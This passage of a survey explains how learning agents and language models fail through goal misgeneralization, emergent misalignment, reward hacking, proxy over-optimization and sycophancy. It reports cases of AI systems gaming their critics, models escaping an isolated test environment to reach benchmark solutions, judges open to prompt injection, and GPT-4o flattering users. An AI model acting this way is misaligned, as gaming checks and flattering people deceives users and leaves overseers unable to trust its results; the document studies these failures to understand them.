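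In another version, the team labelled tasks with years. After training on 2025 tasks, the model performed poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 tasks. The researchers deliberately built these behaviours into the model, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but not how common they are in ordinary training.

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. An earlier version of the study reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model, even though the later tasks were no harder. As training continued, more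 of the network's units stopped responding to any input, the weights grew large, and the remaining units carried less varied information. The researchers preserved plasticity by continually resetting a small fraction of the least useful units.

Later work found a related effect in what agents pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object such as a red cross. Most then trained on a second object. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

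Brown and Young regard this as consistent with loss of plasticity and with "gradient starvation", in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. Gradient starvation requires no damage to the network. If an agent already heads for anything red, it gets reward for reaching red rings from the start, so it has little error from which to learn about rings. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences significantly, so the last thing an agent trained on is a poor guide to what it will pursue.

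### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and touching any obstacle in between is fatal. Only the coin earns a reward.

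Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, giving them 10 points for getting the coin. The agents learned to reach the end of the level reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, avoiding enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before.

The reward in this experiment was correct, since the agent earned points only for the coin. But in every training level, running to the right-hand end led to the coin, so the updates had no reason to favour "get the coin" over "go right". Going right was apparently easier to learn. (Whether the fault lies with the learning element at all is disputed, and a later section returns to it.)

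The success rate can hide this failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the trained agent would seem to have partly learned the intended goal.

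**Moving the coin in training.** Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variety reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

It is a little surprising that so few levels were enough. Suppose an agent that runs right still picks up 55% of the moved coins. If the coin is moved in 2% of levels, the agent loses an average of 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points per level, less than 1% of the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can settle on the wrong goal when the situations that would reveal it are rare enough.

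The paper instead proposes minimising the worst regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible result in a level. An agent that runs past a reachable coin has a regret of 10 in that level, however rare the level is. The paper proves that an idealised version of this training prevents goal misgeneralization. In its experiments, existing methods of this kind did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. They also need revealing levels to be available.

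More variety doesn't always work as quickly as it did in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position over a wider region, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

**Telling it apart from incompetence.** An agent that scores badly in new conditions may simply be lost. To separate the cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

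p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first probability assumes the agent is pursuing a goal, and the second assumes it is following a fixed rule that pursues no goal. Each sums the probability of the path over the possible goals R or rules d, weighted by their prior probabilities η. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but the first probability is higher than the second on average. The team tested this definition on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that went reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so the CoinRun diagnosis relies on observing what the agent does.

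One such observation showed that the agent's policy and value network had learned different wrong lessons. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, which showed that its policy had learned to go right. But its value network, the part that estimates future reward, had learned to value being near the wall. It gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

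**Which goal the agent learns.** In another maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. For Brown and Young's agents, shape usually mattered more than colour. Both teams used convolutional networks, so the type of network alone doesn't determine which feature an agent follows.

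The choices were at least predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the pairs they had not used to fit the scores. They could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history by simulating how policy-gradient updates would change a few hidden variables. Their mazes are far simpler than the settings in which language models work, and it is not yet clear how far the method will carry over.

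### Narrow training with broad effects

In language models, a lesson about one task can spread to unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks in which every example answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, for example, and suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 the same way, the rate of such answers was about 50%. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

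The model here learned by imitating examples rather than from a reward, but as in CoinRun, the learning element could fit the feedback in more than one way. Many changes to the weights would make insecure code more likely, and some of them would also change the model's answers to other questions.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but did not become broadly hostile, whereas the insecure-code models usually kept refusing such requests. The researchers distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralization because the harmful answers are scattered and don't serve any evident goal.

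Stopping training early is not an easy way to prevent broader misalignment. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the insecure code appeared slightly before the broader misalignment, but both kept increasing as training went on. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. However, the model's internal activity before the narrow training predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so what the model had already learned seems to influence where the change spreads.

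How robust the effect is remains open. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse the damage almost immediately. Most of this turned out to depend on the length of the responses. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could push models through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Betley and colleagues themselves found more misaligned answers when the format of the questions resembled the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when different judges score identical outputs, and it describes the cause of the broad spread as still contested. The contrast between the insecure-code models and the controls is therefore better evidence than any particular percentage. (Training that teaches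 a model to exploit its reward can also have broad effects, which the section on reward models covers.)

### Feedback that agents ignore

An agent built on a released language model has fixed weights, so it depends on the text it reads to correct itself during a task. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) examined over 1.5 million lines of records from agents built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the agents often failed to use error messages that included the remedy.

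In 70 recorded cases, an agent called a tool by a generic name such as "final_answer" when the correct name was "final_answer_tool". The error message listed the valid names, but the agent did not correct itself in later steps. In 29 cases, agents supplied parameters that a planning tool didn't have. Others tried to import a forbidden programming library, received a list of the permitted ones, and then tried a different forbidden library. Some retried a failed action with the same parameters until they ran out of steps. The counts show that the failure recurs, but the paper doesn't report how often agents acted on a helpful message.

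*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the tendency to repeat a plan without using a tool's results "feedback blindness". It recommends software that makes the model acknowledge the last result before planning the next action.

Pei and colleagues added what amounts to a separate learning element. When an agent makes an error or completes a subtask, another model call reads the record and writes a short guideline, such as a reminder to define all variables before running code. The system adds the guideline to the agent's instructions, either for the current task or permanently.

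On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require several tools, this raised the success rate from 32.73% to 46.06%. The paper's headline figure of 56.97% also depends on running two versions of the agent, one tuned for efficiency and one for thoroughness, and counting a task as solved if either succeeds. The simpler remedy of having the agent reflect on its results at each step helped much less. On a sample of 100 expert-level questions, it raised accuracy from 15% to 16% and more than doubled the number of model calls. Pei and colleagues also report a gain of 17.5 points with the newer GPT-5.4, so the added guidelines still helped a better model.

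The guidelines cut errors by 42% when they were in the user's message and by 15% when they were in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first. But agents solved more tasks with the guidelines in the system prompt, 46.06% compared with 41.21%. Pei and colleagues suspect that guidelines in the user's message made the agents too compliant, so they stopped looking for an answer too early.

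## The critic, which scores behaviour

A critic consists of an observer and a standard. The observer picks up part of what happened, such as the final position in a chess game, and the standard turns that observation into a verdict. *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control* (Barto, 2003) uses "critic" for whatever process supplies a learner with evaluations of its behaviour. When people learn a movement, some of the evaluation comes from the movement itself, such as seeing a basketball go through the hoop. A trainer can add more, such as praise.

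The critic also needs information about what the agent was supposed to do. Barto describes a simulated arm that Lipitkas and colleagues trained in 1993 to reach for points in space. Its critic gave a score of 1 if the hand stopped at the target. The score fell if the hand finished further away or was still moving as it passed the target. A movement that earned 1 for one target would score badly for another, so the critic needed both the target and the movement to compute a score. After a few thousand attempts, the arm could reach new targets with reasonable accuracy, although the critic never supplied the correct signals for the joints.

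### Three tasks, and three sources for the standard

A critic always evaluates behaviour, and it may also locate the fault and recommend a repair. In Waterman's poker program, one of the examples in *Models of Learning Systems*, the critic did all three. It decided whether a bet was acceptable, identified the features of the game that should have determined the bet, and supplied the bet the program should have made.

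Russell and Norvig's critic only evaluates behaviour, so the learning element has to find the fault (the credit assignment problem) and work out how to fix it. A critic with this narrower job is easier to build, because recognising a bad result usually takes less knowledge than explaining it.

The standard can come from an outside source, built-in knowledge or deeper search. Waterman tried the first two in the same program. In one version, an expert poker player, either a person or another program, judged each bet. In the other, the program used the opponent's next action and a fixed set of axioms to work out what it should have bet. Samuel's checkers program used deeper search when it learned without experts' moves. It looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting boards, and treated the result as a better estimate of the current board's value than its formula gave directly.

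Each source has a weakness. Experts are expensive and sometimes wrong, and axioms cover only what their author thought of. Deeper search can fail to correct a consistent misjudgement, as happened with KataGo. All of these sources also depend on a designer. *Models of Learning Systems* credits the control theorist Tsypkin with the point that learning without a teacher is partly an illusion, because someone chose the standard at the outset.

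### The "critic" of actor-critic methods

The "critic" in actor-critic methods is a learned value function, which changes as the agent does. In the corridor from the first section, the values of −3.375 for S and −1.875 for M are correct only for a policy that moves right 80% of the time. If the agent learns to move right every time, the correct values become −2 and −1. The standard has not changed, since the reward is still −1 for a step right and −2 for a step left. The value function has to change because it predicts this agent's future reward.

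If a value function overrates a situation, the rewards that follow fall short, and the temporal-difference rule lowers the estimate. But if the textbook's critic rewards a bad result, the agent has nothing to check the reward against. Improving the value function only makes it predict the mistaken reward more accurately.

A value function is also called a critic because it evaluates behaviour. Barto notes that the evaluation of a movement may arrive only after the movement ends, and that one remedy is a critic that learns to give useful evaluations straight after each part of it, as a value function does. In the four-part scheme, a value function belongs most naturally with the learning element, since it helps to distribute credit but doesn't decide what counts as success. Mitchell's checkers critic combines a fixed standard with a value function, since its scores for finished games are fixed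 but its other scores change with the agent's formula.

### Four faults

A critic can fail because its standard is only a proxy for good behaviour, because the agent can fool the observer, because its verdicts are noisy or biased, or because they come too rarely to learn from. The taxi's critic, which listens to other drivers, could have all four faults. Drivers may swear at a taxi for keeping to the speed limit, so their good temper is only a proxy for good driving. The taxi can stop the critic from hearing them by closing its windows and playing loud music. Some drivers swear at everybody, which adds noise, and some dislike taxis, which adds bias. On an empty road nobody reacts, even to a turn that would kill someone in traffic. The right fix depends on the fault, since a better microphone would help with the music but not with the speed limit.

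A well-known case of a fooled observer comes from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning from human preferences. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes how a robot that should have grasped an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which tricked the reward model (the next section covers these models). The standard was sound, since the designers did want the robot to grasp the object. But from a single viewpoint, a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. A second camera might have exposed the trick without any change to the standard. An agent that interferes with the camera itself is tampering, which a later section covers.

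Random noise in the critic's verdicts is less serious. Barto illustrates this with a game that the cyberneticist Mikhail Tsetlin described in 1965. Each player raises one or two fingers without seeing the others. A referee pays each player a fixed amount with a probability that depends only on the share of players who raised one finger. A player's pay therefore depends mostly on luck and on other people. Even so, if every player follows a good enough learning rule, the group settles on a share at which no small change would improve the chance of payment.

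Repeated tries average out random errors in the critic's scores, but not bias. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0.9, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 tries of each action, the better one has the higher average score about 76% of the time. After 10,000 tries, this is practically certain. Now suppose the critic also adds 0.2 to every score for the worse action. The better action then has the higher average only 24% of the time after 100 tries, and almost never after 10,000, so more practice makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

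If the critic rewards success too rarely, the learner has nothing to learn from. The simulated arm had to choose six numbers for each movement. If its critic had given 1 for a successful reach and 0 for everything else, and if each number had to fall within the right tenth of its range, a random attempt would have had a one-in-a-million chance of success. Until the first success, every attempt would have scored 0, however close it came. The graded score solved this by rewarding partial success.

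### Proxies that pay for the wrong thing

Rewards for partial success can introduce a proxy. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible. DeepMind (2020) explains that the agent also earned a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, so it could score more by circling and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016), the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. The critic therefore rated it above them, even though it never completed the course.

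Designers can add such rewards safely if they derive them from a "potential", a number Φ attached to each situation. The extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is then:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is the distance covered along the course and there is no discount (γ = 1), the boat earns 50 for moving 50 metres forward and loses 50 for coming back, so any loop adds up to zero. The reward from the green blocks had no such cancelling term, so the boat could collect it on every lap. DeepMind notes that shaping rewards can change the best policy when they are not potential-based.

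The vacuum cleaner in *Intelligent Agents* has the same fault in a simpler form. If its designers score it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, it can clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean it up again. If the floor holds 100 grams of dirt and each round takes ten minutes, a cleaner that stops when the floor is clean collects 100 grams, while one that keeps dumping the dirt collects 4,800.

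Russell and Norvig advise designers to score what they want in the environment, here a clean floor, and not how they think the agent should behave. A good cleaner collects dirt, and a good racer presumably hits blocks on the way round, but these are behaviours rather than the results the designer wants. Designers who score the clean floor still have to decide, for example, whether it matters how the work is spread over the day. One cleaner might do a mediocre job all day while another alternates between energetic cleaning and long breaks, and both could achieve the same average cleanliness.

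### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy could ever be safe in the strict sense that improving the proxy score never lowers the true one. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π by the true standard and J₂(π) its expected total by the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, that the standards rank in opposite orders:

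J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. The proxy may then score two policies equally when one is truly better, but it can't score the worse one higher.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the rooms that the proxy counts.

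This result depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen can score a worse policy higher, which makes the proxy and the true reward a hackable pair. For example, a policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time has a proxy score of 0.4 and a true score of 1.4.

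The main theorem generalises this to any collection of policies that includes an "open set", meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities. On such a collection, a proxy reward and the true reward can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A reward that gives every policy the same value gives the agent nothing to learn from.

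The proof is short for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode and then follow one of two policies to the end. Two unhackable standards must share a best policy, since otherwise the best policy under each would be ranked in opposite orders. They must share a worst policy for the same reason. Mixing the best and worst policies in different proportions then gives every score between the extremes. Suppose another policy scores the same as a mixture with 30% of the best policy by the true standard, but the same as one with 50% by the proxy. A mixture with 40% would score higher than that policy by the true standard and lower by the proxy, which makes the pair hackable. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so the two standards must rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues need a longer argument for agents that choose afresh in each situation,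 but they reach the same conclusion.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, but it assumes nothing about how the environment responds. It still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies with almost no randomness, because both collections contain open sets. But if the list of policies is finite and they don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the true standard nor empty.

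Skalse and colleagues say that this definition may be too strict, because a single reversal anywhere makes a pair hackable, even if it would never come up in training. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so a dishwashing score that ignores climate change is hackable, but that omission isn't worrying. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, but predicting how often hacking will happen or how much harm it will do requires knowing how proxies and true values are related.

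### How much of a high score is real

The simplest model treats the proxy score U as the true value V plus an error X. Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a policy scores 2, how good is it really? V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each contributes half. The expected true value is 1. The general formula is:

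E[V | U = u] = u × σ²_V / (σ²_V + σ²_X)

where σ_V and σ_X are the two standard deviations. If the errors have twice the spread of the true values, a score of 2 implies an expected true value of only 0.4.

The score overstates the value of whatever the designer uses it to select, much like the optimizer's curse in the section on the performance element. But here a higher score still means a higher expected value. A designer who keeps picking the top scorer will get less value than the scores suggest, but the choice will still be right on average.

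That stops being true when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A very high score takes both a good policy and a lucky error when errors are normal, but is more likely to come from one enormous error when they are heavy-tailed. The table compares normal errors with errors from a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, with scale 1. True values are normally distributed in both cases.

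| Proxy score | Expected true value with normal errors | Expected true value with Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected true value back to what it would be without selection. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and the true value has no upper limit, the same selection makes the expected true value grow without limit.

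They also examined the penalty that developers usually add, when training a language model with a learned reward, for drifting away from the original model's behaviour. With heavy-tailed errors, a model could evade this penalty by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely producing an output with an absurdly high score. For example, an output that scores a million, produced once in 200,000 answers, adds 5 to the average. The more extreme the score, the less often the model needs to produce it, so the penalty shrinks towards zero while the true quality of the answers hardly changes.

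Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models and mostly didn't find them. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. But they think the error is not independent of true value in practice, and light tails offer no protection if the agent can trade true value for error. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort. Each unit spent on quality adds 1 to both the true value and the score, while each unit spent on appearances adds 1.5 to the score alone. The agent gets its best score, 15, by spending everything on appearances and producing nothing of value, even though no error is extreme.

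### Stronger agents and misspecified rewards

If an agent has to find a proxy's weakness before it can exploit it, a more capable agent may do worse by the true standard. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of very different sizes on each reward. With five of the nine, larger networks got a lower true reward, and in four of those the fall was sudden.

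In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars merging onto a busy highway. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. For example, if 20 highway cars travel at 20 metres a second while one car merges at 15, the average is 19.8. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 22, the average rises to 21.0, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

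Whether a proxy failed as networks grew seemed to depend on the kind of flaw it had. Four of the proxies measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these failed. Four others replaced or left out part of the true aim, for example by using speed in place of journey time, and three of these failed. The ninth measured speed only near the merge, and it failed too. Nine proxies is a small sample, however, and a proxy could also fail for reasons other than network size. A Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth flying did not fail as networks grew, but the true reward fell when the agent trained for longer.

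One of the five failures is open to dispute. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, including emergency visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, so Pan and colleagues counted a medically safer treatment as a failure. They justify this from the standpoint of a patient who can't afford the insulin, but others might prefer the proxy.

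Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward doesn't reliably catch bad proxies. In these experiments, the correlation was positive in most cases, including several that failed. A correlation covers only the behaviour in the sample, and a stopped car on a ramp doesn't appear in the data until a network has learned to stop there. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, where it had less than a 60% chance of rating a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

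Later research has mostly been about how strongly to optimise a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews proposals to limit how strongly an agent optimises, along with studies that measure what happens when a proxy is optimised harder. It describes the known cases of reward hacking as typically benign. In a July 2026 case that was not benign, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they reached the benchmark's solutions. Pan and colleagues' highway agents, by contrast, could control only a car's accelerator. The 2026 incident fits their warning about capable agents, but it can't confirm the trend they measured because it involved no comparison with weaker models.

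## Reward models, graders and tests as critics of language models

Besides the reward models described in the first section, developers can use a second language model to judge answers. For code, they can run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. These critics rely on different information about an answer, so they make different mistakes.

### Reward models

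People tend to be inconsistent when they mark an essay out of ten, but they can usually say which of two essays they prefer. A reward model learns from such choices. Its developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores imply a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a gap of 1 in A's favor implies 73%, and a gap of 2 implies 88%. For each recorded choice, training raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, with a larger change when the formula had given that choice a low probability. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged, and a single score can be interpreted only by comparing it with others.

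The formula turns disagreement between people into a small gap in reward. If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer and 40% prefer a blunt one, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy that maximises this reward will give the flattering answer every time, even to the 40% who prefer the blunt one.

A reward model normally receives only the prompt and the answer, so it can't run the code in an answer, look up a claim or find out whether the advice worked. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs that each contained a good answer and one written to exploit a weakness in the scoring. The models gave the good answer the higher score in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are averages, and results on some weaknesses were much worse. In a category called "hedge stripping", which presumably means removing an answer's caveats,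 one model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than one with 3 billion in most categories.

### Model judges

A developer can also have a language model judge an answer, given the question and a list of criteria. The developer can then change the standard just by rewriting the criteria. If the judge also receives the record of an agent's actions, it can check how the agent got its result. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) notes that such a judge's reliability depends on the quality of the criteria and on the model's ability and resistance to prompt injection, meaning text in the answer that acts as an instruction to the judge. The paper also reports that Anthropic undid part of a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned.

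Model judges are hard to evaluate because people disagree with each other too. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used several of them to decide whether agents had earned their passing scores honestly. A primary judge gave a verdict, another judge challenged it, and a different model settled disagreements. Two of the researchers separately labelled 39 of the cases as legitimate, unearned or deliberate exploitation. They agreed on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31. That is a good result, but it covers only cases clear enough for two people to agree on. In the other eight, the same researcher always gave the harsher label.

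Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is also a poor guide to how well a judge will work in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges did better on fixed tests, but this advantage usually reversed once a model trained on their verdicts. Some half-trained judges also produced better models than fully trained ones. The paper measures quality with a learned reference model, so people might rank the results differently.

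Developers sometimes train a judge by rewarding it for agreeing with an expert. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed a model two possible actions, one from an expert and one from an untrained model. The model being trained received a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action and 0.1 for choosing the other, if that action was permitted. Choosing an equally good alternative therefore earned only a tenth of the reward. They assumed that the alternatives were usually worse, which was reasonable for their tasks, and the training helped agents act better later. The assumption would become less reasonable as the model approached the expert's level.

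### Automatic tests

A unit test gives the same code the same result every time, and a confident tone doesn't affect it. But it checks only the cases that its author included. If the tests for a sorting program never use a list with repeated numbers, they will pass a program that deletes the repeats. Tests also usually check the final code and not how the agent produced it, so an agent that finds a copy of the solution gets the same score as one that works the problem out.

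### When a better score means a worse answer

A model trained against an imperfect critic often improves at first and then gets worse, even as the critic's scores for it keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, selected answers by proxy score, and then checked the gold model's scores for those answers.

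One method of selection was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The researchers measured its strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the selected answers differ, as a distribution, from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score followed this curve:

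R = d(a − bd)

The gold score R starts at 0 for the original model. The initial gain per unit of d is a, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The table uses illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.1.

| Candidates per answer (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
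| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

With these values, nobody could sample enough answers to reach the peak. But if b were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and sampling more would make the chosen answer worse. Gao and colleagues found the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

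Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R = d(a − b ln d), and needed much more divergence for the same gain, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Developers often add a penalty on divergence to prevent over-optimization, but the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at the same divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

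If the proxy's errors had been independent of quality and normally distributed, as in the previous section's example, a higher proxy score would always have meant a higher expected gold score. The gold score fell, so the errors must have been of another kind. Larger language models did not over-optimise more, unlike the larger agents that Pan and colleagues studied. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

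### Newer tests of the law

The 2022 results came from models of the GPT-3 generation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, to find how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. Gao and colleagues had varied M without finding a simple formula. The new study trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

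Their theory treats the task as picking the best of many random draws with the help of imperfect comparisons. If K is the limit on divergence, the gain grows roughly as:

√min(ln M, K)

With few comparisons, ln M is smaller than K, and allowing more divergence only adds a risk of over-optimization. With many comparisons, K is the limit, and the model could safely move further from its starting point. The square root of K is d, so this agrees with the early, rising part of the 2022 curve.

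Under this formula, the ceiling rises very slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises it by about 40%. Doubling the ceiling would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from 600 to about 130 billion.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to choose between them. The square root fit more clearly better for the larger proxies. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels, although the fit was a little looser. Aouad and colleagues have extended the law to the amount of data, but they did not directly refit the falling part of the 2022 curve. They also selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new policy, and again used a model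 in place of people.

### The GPT-4o update

Over-optimization also occurs outside experiments. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company believes went wrong.

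OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

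A small calculation shows how this can happen without any signal being useless. Suppose that the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the users' clicks give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the clicks have a weight of 10%, the candid answer wins by 0.94 to 0.63. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The order changes once the clicks have a weight of about 44%. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not given the real weights in its account.)

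The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The metrics for such trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the trial could not independently check a model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

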